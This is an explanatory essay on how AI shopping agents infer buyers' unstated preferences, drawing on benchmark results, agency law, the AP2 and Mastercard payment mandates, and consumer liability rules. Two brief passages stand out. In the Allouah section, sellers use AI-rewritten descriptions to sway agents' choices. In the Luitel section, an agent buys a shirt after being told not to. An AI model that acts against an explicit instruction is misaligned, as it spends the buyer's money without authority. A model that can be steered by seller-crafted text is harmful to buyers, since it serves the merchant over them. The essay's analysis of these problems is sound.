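| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.7% | 45.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.9% | 51.7% | 80.6% |

Zhang and colleagues report that agents had more trouble detecting constraints in the environment, such as opening hours, than requirements the user had stated. The figures in the table do not isolate that difficulty, because an agent could also fail a task by adding up the costs wrongly or missing a coupon, which are planning errors rather than inference errors.

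Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 got only 8.6% of baskets right, compared with 54.2% with maximum reasoning. On the iPhone scenarios, extra reasoning barely helped. This may be because a shopping task with coupons involves many calculations that benefit from more time, while the AirPods scenario depends on the agent realizing that stereo sound is a problem. Even on the baskets, reasoning didn't help every model, as Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well with and without it.

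### What decides the purchase when the agent infers nothing

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces a mock online shop called ACES to test what determines an agent's choice when it knows nothing about the buyer. The shop shows eight products in two rows of four, taken from real Amazon listings in categories such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent is told that the buyer has no particular requirements and is instructed to "use your best judgment about what would work well for a typical person".

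Three models favoured different products when offered the same selection. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. If Claude and GPT-4.1 shopped for the same group of buyers, they would therefore buy different watches for at least about a fifth of them. Some stapler brands never sold.

The researchers then generated 500 versions of the page for each of the eight categories. They shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached tags at random. Because chance decided which product got which treatment, any consistent effect on the agent's choices must come from the treatment. They estimated these effects with a logit model, in which each product has a score:

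U = position + tags + (b₁ × log price) + (b₂ × rating) + (b₃ × log number of reviews) + product

The last term covers anything else about that particular product that makes the model more likely to pick it. The chance that the agent picks a product is its exp(U) divided by the sum of exp(U) for all eight products.

If the eight products were identical, an agent should pick each one 12.5% of the time. The published estimates for position imply something very different:

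| Model | Favourite place on the page | Chance | Least favoured place | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | top row, second column | 27% | bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | top row, first column | 37% | bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | top row, third column | 20% | bottom row, second column | 6% |

An agent's preference for certain positions matters only when the products differ. For GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the top left multiplies its odds of being chosen over any product that stays in place by nearly nine. This can make a strong contender of a product the model would otherwise seldom buy.

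A "Sponsored" tag also made all three models less likely to choose a product, while an "Overall Pick" badge made them more likely to. Both responses are guesses about what the buyer wants. Many people distrust advertisements, and some would welcome a recommendation, but the shop awards the badge, so an agent that relies on it partly lets the shop decide what the buyer wanted.

Sellers can influence an agent's choice too. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description to appeal to agents, one round of changes significantly raised the product's sales in 25% of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent.

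These agents followed stated requirements well, and the newer models almost never failed when the buyer named a budget, colour or brand. The agents were less reliable about unstated preferences that almost any buyer would have. When the eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When the only difference was that one listing's rating was 0.1 points higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. Larger differences in price or rating reduced these errors.

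Telling an agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. Replacing the web page with a plain ranked list of product data did not either, so the cause isn't how the models view a page. Telling the agent that the buyer was price-sensitive made it pay more attention to price, but position still mattered. Stating even one preference therefore helps, but the agent still fills the other gaps as before.

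The models date from 2025, and their particular preferences have probably changed. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one, and its choice of products shifted substantially. After such an update, a buyer may start to get different toothpaste from the same instructions. The mock shop also had only eight items and no product pages, so an agent that could read more about each product might rely less on the product's position.

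### Are people any better?

People also find it difficult to buy for someone else. In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (1993), the economist Joel Waldfogel asked students what their presents had cost and how much they valued them, apart from sentiment. He estimated that gift-giving destroyed between a tenth and a third of the gifts' value. Gifts from friends and partners kept more of their value than gifts from extended family, as one would expect if knowing the recipient helps. The size of the loss is disputed, and a similar 1996 survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway found that recipients valued their gifts, on average, at more than they had cost.

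In *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences* (2006), Davy Lerouge and Luk Warlop found that people often predict even their partners' preferences inaccurately. Knowing someone well can also make people worse at using feedback about that person's tastes, because they fall back on what they already believe. A shopping agent makes much the same mistake if it has stored "likes brand A" and overlooks the evidence against it.

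Gifts are an imperfect comparison because the giver often wants to surprise the recipient and may care more about the gesture than about the recipient's exact taste. A supermarket worker replacing an out-of-stock item is much closer to a shopping agent, because the worker knows what the customer ordered but not why. If the shop has run out of unsweetened almond milk, the sweetened kind suits a customer who avoids dairy but not one who avoids sugar. Customers can refuse a replacement, so shops could compare refusal rates for replacements chosen by staff and by software.

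In the flight experiment by Qiu and colleagues, people did better than some language models and worse than others on the same task. But the simulated travellers had odd tastes, which removed much of the advantage people get from knowing what other people are like. Anyone can attempt Visa's shopping scenarios on its website. If enough people do, their pass rate would show whether 57% is poor or about what a helpful stranger would manage.

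### Who decides what the buyer wanted?

In most of these tests, the designers decided which purchase counts as correct. Du and colleagues started each task from a real product, set the requirements in code, and then had a language model write the shopper's request. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their database until each task had exactly one best solution. In *RealWorldShop*, the simulated user has constraints and a disclosure plan, both hidden from the agent.

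This makes the marking reliable, because there is no dispute about what the shopper meant. But it also gives the shopper a complete list of needs, which real buyers often don't have, and usually leaves only one right answer. Du and colleagues accept any product that meets every requirement, but only 83 of the 1,838 correct answers were products other than the target. With about ten requirements drawn from one product, few others can qualify. A real buyer might have been happy with several of the chargers that counted as failures.

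All-or-nothing marking also lowers the scores sharply. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only about 60% of the time. Such marking is sensible for hard limits but less so for mild preferences, because a slightly wrong colour that the buyer may barely notice counts as much as a television that the family can't use.

For the iPhone scenarios, an author and two experts had to agree. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that the scenarios still reflect their authors' perspectives and may not represent users of other cultures, ages or technical backgrounds. Experts could easily misjudge a request for "the cheapest flight to Boston". They might agree that an unnecessary stop is unacceptable and mark an agent down for booking one to save $30. Yet most of the Dutch travellers in Moleman and colleagues' survey would have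 paid almost nothing extra for a direct flight if the journey took the same time.

Asking the buyer instead works well for hard limits, since buyers know about their own allergies. It works less well for trade-offs, because a buyer who judges only the delivered product can't compare it with the ones the agent rejected. In Project Deal, some people preferred the weaker model's results. Purchase records, which supply the target items in CoShop, don't rely on what people say, but they don't show what buyers would have asked an agent for or whether they would buy the same item again.

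Evaluators can detect some faults without deciding what the buyer wanted. Allouah and colleagues call shopping a field without correct labels, and they use their shop to measure what changes an agent's choice. Hardly any buyer wants the choice of toothpaste to depend on which column it appears in, so a large position effect is a fault whatever the buyer's taste. Buying different televisions for the same shopper on three attempts is also a fault, unless the televisions are equally good. These checks can't show that an agent has understood the buyer, because an agent that always bought the most expensive item would pass them all.

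A more direct test would have real buyers write a short instruction and then, without seeing the agent's choice, pick a product themselves from the same listings. Their partners and some strangers could also choose based on the instruction, which would give researchers a human score to compare with the agent's. Researchers could ask the buyers about any hard limits separately. Some buyers should choose again a few weeks later, because their choices may change. Suppose a buyer picks Flight C 80% of the time and Flight B 20% of the time. Two of that buyer's choices would match only 68% of the time, and an agent could match the buyer at most 80% of the time, by always booking C.

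## Whose reading of the instruction counts, and who pays for a wrong one?

Suppose a buyer asks an agent for "the cheapest flight to Boston on Friday" and gets a 14-hour journey. The buyer will object that they didn't mean a trip like that, and the agent's developer can reply that the agent followed the instruction as worded. Courts have long dealt with the same kind of dispute between people, and their rules for human agents follow neither the buyer's private meaning nor the literal wording alone.

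Many US courts rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024) reprints, lets an agent do what the principal, here the buyer, designates or implies through words and conduct, plus whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Both kinds of authority depend on what the agent "reasonably understands" when deciding how to act. For example, someone asked to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console.

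The section then defines a reasonable interpretation. If the agent knows what the principal means by the words, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent must read the words as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context, any circumstances the agent has notice of, and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal.

An agent who makes a sensible but wrong guess has still acted with authority, and the principal bears the cost. In Lieber's example, the servant sent for meat only has to bring home what a sensible servant in that kitchen would have chosen.

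The test also limits what an agent may agree to while carrying out an instruction. In one of the Restatement's examples, a photographer lets her manager deposit cheques from publishers. One cheque has a condition on the back that anyone who endorses it gives up all claims against the publisher. The manager may deposit the cheque but has no authority to give up the claims. By the same reasoning, an assistant sent to order coffee has no authority to accept a monthly subscription in the small print.

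### Flight A and the $36 coffee

Suppose a human travel agent takes the Boston request and finds the three flights. If the buyer has often told the agent that travel time never matters to them, the agent knows what the request means. Flight A is then right, and booking Flight C would exceed the agent's authority.

If the agent knows nothing about the buyer, Flight A is hard to defend. Someone who books flights for a living knows that few callers expect 14 hours of travel to a city two and a half hours away. But Flight C isn't clearly safe either, since the buyer asked for the cheapest flight. A court might accept either booking as reasonable, but a careful human agent would call the buyer and ask.

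The legal scholar Deborah DeMott led the drafting of the Restatement as its Reporter. In *Defining agency and its scope* (2015), she distinguishes an agent, who acts as an extension of the principal, from fiduciaries who substitute their own judgement of what is best for someone. The principal can send new instructions at any point, so the agent has to interpret instructions as the agent reasonably believes the principal would wish at the time of acting.

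This rules out booking Flight C because the buyer looks tired and ought to rest. It also rules out following an old instruction literally after the facts have changed. Suppose a buyer gave a standing instruction to reorder coffee, and brand A then doubled in price to $36 while brand B fell to $18. The nine earlier orders don't show whether the buyer cared about the brand or the price, so DeMott's standard suggests calling the buyer.

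The airline can usually keep the money, whichever ticket the travel agent buys. DeMott notes that private limits on an agent's authority don't bind outsiders who are unaware of them. If the agent broke those limits, the principal claims the loss from the agent instead.

### Why software is not an agent in law

A buyer can't make that claim against a program. Under the common-law definition that DeMott sets out, agency requires two persons who both consent to the relationship. One must act on the other's behalf and under the other's control, and must owe the other loyalty. Software can't consent, owe loyalty or pay damages, and a comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them.

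The company that runs the program is a legal person and could in principle be the buyer's agent, but this may be hard to establish, as a case against Priceline shows. Its "Name Your Own Price" service let customers give dates, an area, a star rating and a bid, and then chose the hotel for them. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less, and it kept the difference without telling customers. Customers sued, arguing that Priceline was their travel agent and had breached its duty of loyalty. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the customers had not shown an agency relationship.

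Electronic-transactions law settles the narrower question of whether a contract exists. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

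Under these laws, the airline has a customer, but the laws include no test of whether the program interpreted its own user's instructions reasonably. The 1999 act lets people undo some mistakes, but only those they make themselves when dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 11 instead of 1 on a site that offers no chance to correct it.

The UN's trade law commission went further in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. One article would stop a seller from relying on an automated action that the buyer could not reasonably have expected, if the seller knew or should have known that the buyer didn't expect it. States can choose whether to adopt the article. Even where they do, an airline has little reason to suspect that someone who bought a cheap two-stop ticket didn't want it.

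### What a buyer can put on record

Payment companies have concentrated on proving what the buyer authorised. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. AP2 records the buyer's authorisation in mandates, which are signed digital records. When the buyer is absent, version 0.2 works as follows, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

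1. The agent turns the buyer's request into two "open" mandates, one limiting what it may buy and one limiting how it may pay.
2. A trusted screen shows these limits to the buyer, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The agent shops alone and fills a basket, which the merchant signs.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact basket and payment.
5. The merchant checks the basket against the purchase limits, and the payment companies check the payment against the payment limits. Either can refuse.

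If the buyer is present, they approve the final basket directly. No language model may run the trusted screen, and ordinary code must carry out the checks.

The limits come from a short list. The first two fields in this table belong to the purchase mandate, which AP2's *Checkout Mandate* describes, and the other eight belong to the payment mandate.

| Field | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
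| Allowed merchants | the shops the agent may use | one travel site |
| Line items | acceptable product codes, with titles and a quantity | one ticket, Flight B or C |
| Amount range | the size of a payment | at most $170 |
| Budget | the total of repeated payments | $300 of coffee |
| Agent recurrence | how often the agent may pay, and how many times | monthly, 12 times |
| Allowed payees | who may receive the money | the same travel site |
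| Allowed payment instruments | the cards or accounts | a personal card only |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | the firms that may start a bank payment | one named firm |
| Execution date | when the payment may happen | by Thursday |
| Reference | the purchase mandate that the payment belongs to | this trip only |

The list has no field for brand, stops, travel time, arrival time or ingredients. "Execution date" is the date of the payment, so even the Friday in "a flight on Friday" is recorded only through the product code of a particular flight.

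An agent can express many unstated constraints by leaving products off the mandate's list. If it lists only Flights B and C, the merchant must reject Flight A. But the agent must work out that the buyer would dislike A before it drafts the mandate, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats how an agent works out the task as out of scope. The mandate also doesn't record why A is missing. If the airline adds a $150 nonstop an hour later, the agent can't buy it without a new approval, even though it is better than every flight on the list.

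Some requests don't fit product codes. One of AP2's examples is to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The mandate can record the quantity and the price limit, but it has no field for "close to the main stage", and tickets that aren't yet on sale may have no codes.

Version 0.1 had room for such wishes. Its "intent mandate" included a free-text description, and the sample in AP2's *A2A Extension* reads "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". The mandate could also require that the purchase be refundable. Version 0.2 defines no field for either. Code can't check whether shoes are cool, so dropping the description makes the mandate easier to enforce, but it also removes a place where the buyer's own words could have served as evidence.

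Buyers may also want to hide their price limit from the seller, who could raise the price to meet it. The instructions for a sample AP2 agent, reproduced on the blog ArthurChiao, forbid including the user's price guidance in the intent mandate because the merchant will see it. Version 0.2 of AP2 puts the maximum price in the payment mandate, which the agent sends to payment companies.

Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), also leaves some of a buyer's requirements unenforced. It lets a buyer approve a request such as a racket and some balls for under $300 from one named shop. Payment systems enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant. The record can include brand, colour and size, but only for information.

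A buyer's approval under Mastercard's draft can last from 24 hours to 30 days. Suppose a buyer approves coffee purchases of up to $40 when brand A costs $18, and the agent buys a bag for $36 three weeks later. The purchase passes every check, but DeMott's standard would require a human assistant to consider what the buyer wants now. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. This reduces the problem but doesn't suit a standing order.

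### Why no form can list every condition

A longer list of fields in AP2 would help. To add a field, developers must specify a name for the constraint, a data format and an algorithm for checking it. This would be easy for "at most one stop" but not for "not too tiring", because no algorithm can check that.

Agreements always leave things out, and Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts, and others showed how much depends on these gaps. Economists give three reasons for them. People fail to foresee some events, find others too much trouble to write down, and can't prove others in court even when both sides know what happened. All three apply to a purchase. The buyer never thinks of a 14-hour flight to Boston, doesn't bother to rule out a middle seat, and couldn't prove that a coffee tastes stale.

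Leaving conditions out of an instruction can be sensible. Suppose a buyer has 500 possible conditions for a trip. Each takes ten seconds to write, and leaving it out costs $200 once in 10,000 trips. If the buyer's time is worth $30 an hour, writing one condition costs about eight cents and prevents an expected loss of two cents, so the buyer should write none of them. But there is still about a 5% chance that at least one will matter on a given trip.

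Hart's theory concerns who has the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't mention. Within a signed mandate, the agent decides. A human agent's duty of loyalty limits how it may use that freedom, but a program owes no such duty. In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the researchers behind inverse reward design, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that courts and shared norms fill the gaps in human contracts, and that AI systems would need some equivalent.

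### A dispute over a purchase that passed every check

Suppose on Wednesday the Boston buyer asks for the cheapest flight on Friday. They have a wedding there that evening. They don't mention it, but it is in a calendar the agent can read. The agent drafts a mandate for one ticket from one travel site, for no more than $170, and lists flights A, B and C as acceptable. The buyer approves it with a fingerprint, and the agent buys Flight A for $129. On Thursday the buyer notices that Flight A lands after the wedding, buys Flight C for $168, and asks for the $129 back.

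The records show that the buyer approved these limits, that the merchant offered this ticket at this price, and that the purchase was within every limit. An outsider could not have altered the records without detection.

They don't show that the buyer asked for "the cheapest flight", that the wedding was in the calendar, or that the agent saw faster flights and passed them over. They may not even show that the buyer knew about the 14 hours, since each product on the list has only a code and a title. If the agent were human, the case might depend on the calendar, because it would have given the agent notice of the wedding. Only the agent's provider is likely to have a log of whether the program opened the calendar.

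AP2's first version included a table of likely disputes, with two entries for wrong choices by the agent. In one, the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the buyer approves the final basket. In the other, the agent buys something that violates the signed instructions. Flight A fits neither entry, because the buyer never saw the final basket and the purchase violated nothing they had signed. The law firm FBT Gibbons, in *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong*, expects disputes of this kind, in which a system follows its configured rules but doesn't meet the buyer's real expectations. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a proposed protocol for disputes between agents, rejects the assumption that valid cryptographic proof means a party got what the contract promised.

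Better records would settle some disputes. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, discusses a case in which a buyer tells an agent "Find me a shirt for less than $30, but do not buy it" and the agent buys the shirt anyway. He proposes that the provider keep the original request, turn it into limits that the buyer approves, and attach the same reference number to every company's record of the task. Investigators could then compare the limits with the original request.

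The wording of the request would be enough to prove the buyer right about the shirt. For Flight A, the original request was for "the cheapest flight", which helps the provider. A log of what the agent had read and which flights it had rejected would help the buyer more than the request would. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved.

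### What the buyer can get back

Liability under consumer law depends mostly on whether the buyer authorised the payment and whether the seller delivered what it sold. When an agent guesses wrong about an unstated constraint, the purchase usually still meets both conditions.

| Problem | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A, bought two days ahead | no general right to cancel | no general right to cancel | no general right to cancel |
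| Unopened coffee of the wrong brand | depends on the shop's policy | 14 days to withdraw | 14 days to cancel |
| Card payment the buyer never authorised | buyer owes at most $50 on a credit card | refund, usually less at most €50 | refund, usually less at most £35 |

European and British buyers have a right to cancel online purchases without giving a reason, even if the mistake was an agent's, though they may have to pay for return postage. This right doesn't apply to passenger transport, hotel rooms for set dates or food that spoils quickly, which are among the things an agent is most likely to buy. The US has no general equivalent for online shopping, and its 24-hour rule for cancelling airline tickets doesn't cover a flight two days away.

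The third row of the table matters if the agent had no permission to buy at all. US credit card law defines unauthorised use as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. That definition fits a program badly because a program isn't a person, a buyer who saved a card in the agent's account may have given the agent apparent authority, and a buyer who keeps the goods has benefited. Geoffrey Fowler never told Operator to buy eggs, but a bank could still raise all three points. The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI, Consumer Payments* acknowledges possible gaps in the two main US payment laws, the Truth in Lending Act and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act.

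A chargeback, in which the bank takes the money back from the seller under the card network's rules, has similar limits. ATXP's *Agent Payment Dispute Resolution*, a payment vendor's guide, gives a window of about 120 days for Visa and Mastercard disputes. Typical grounds are fraud, non-delivery and goods that don't match their description, but Flight A matches its description. In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes credit card companies liable for many purchases above £100, but only if the seller broke the contract or misled the buyer.

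That leaves a claim against the company that runs the agent. EU law requires digital services to perform as consumers can reasonably expect, and UK law requires traders to provide services with reasonable care and skill. A buyer could argue that a competent booking service would have noticed the 14 hours. It is unclear how a court would treat one bad booking. In the US, much would depend on the provider's terms.

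The EU's new product liability rules apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, such as money spent on a useless ticket. A buyer who has an allergic reaction to snacks the agent ordered might have a claim, but would need to show that the software was defective. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

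### Who should bear the loss?

*Your AI can shop for you*, an October 2026 report by the Utah news station KSL, describes a warning from Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others that buyers may well have to pay if they authorised an agent to purchase things and it misunderstood them. The Consumer Bankers Association does not call for immediate regulation.

Card companies differ on who is responsible for an agent's errors. A newsletter from an AI vendor, TinyFish's *Four Stories About the Same Purchase*, reports that Visa's rulebook holds consumers responsible for an agent's actions "as if" they had made the purchase themselves. The design agency Ergomania contrasts a provider that leaves an agent's errors with the consumer with one that covers them, as long as it has authenticated the buyer's intent.

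Google stated its position most clearly in the first version of AP2. The company wanted liability to stay close to existing rules and to fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer in the vast majority of cases. The AI agent would be accountable only if one of its "load bearing" decisions proved wrong. Google's example was a fraudster taking over the agent's account, a very different problem from an ordinary misreading of "cheapest". Version 0.2 leaves dispute resolution outside its scope.

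Merchants may end up paying for an agent's mistakes, whatever the rules say. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reports on a June industry panel where Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya called liability "wide open" and said companies were negotiating it one by one. The technology consultant Matt Maher expected big companies to protect themselves through their terms, but said that if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would still complain to the Gap and expect a refund. Ben Leventhal, who runs a restaurant rewards company, expected merchants to keep bearing the risk of fraud, as they do in most online sales.

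Consumer groups want more of the risk to fall on AI companies. Consumer Reports has worked with Stanford researchers on "loyal agents" that would owe users something like the duty a human agent owes. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argued during the debate on AI liability that consumers should not have to prove what went wrong inside a system they can't inspect.

Making providers pay for every unwanted purchase would be expensive. If one booking in 1,000 lost the buyer $386, the loss from booking Flight A instead of Flight C, covering those losses would cost about 39 cents a booking. But buyers who change their minds can also claim that the agent misread them. If 5% of buyers made claims of that size, the cost would rise to about $19 a booking, and honest buyers would pay it through higher fees.

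Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in a 1989 article that the law should sometimes fill gaps in contracts with a default that pushes the better-informed side to speak up. Their argument suggests a way to divide losses between provider and buyer. The agent knows that Flight A takes 14 hours and can easily tell the buyer, so the provider should pay if the agent books the flight without mentioning this. Only the buyer knows about a nut allergy that they have never mentioned or stored anywhere the agent can read, so the buyer should pay for snacks they can't eat. If the allergy is in the order history or the calendar, the provider should pay, because under the Restatement's test a human agent would have had notice of it.
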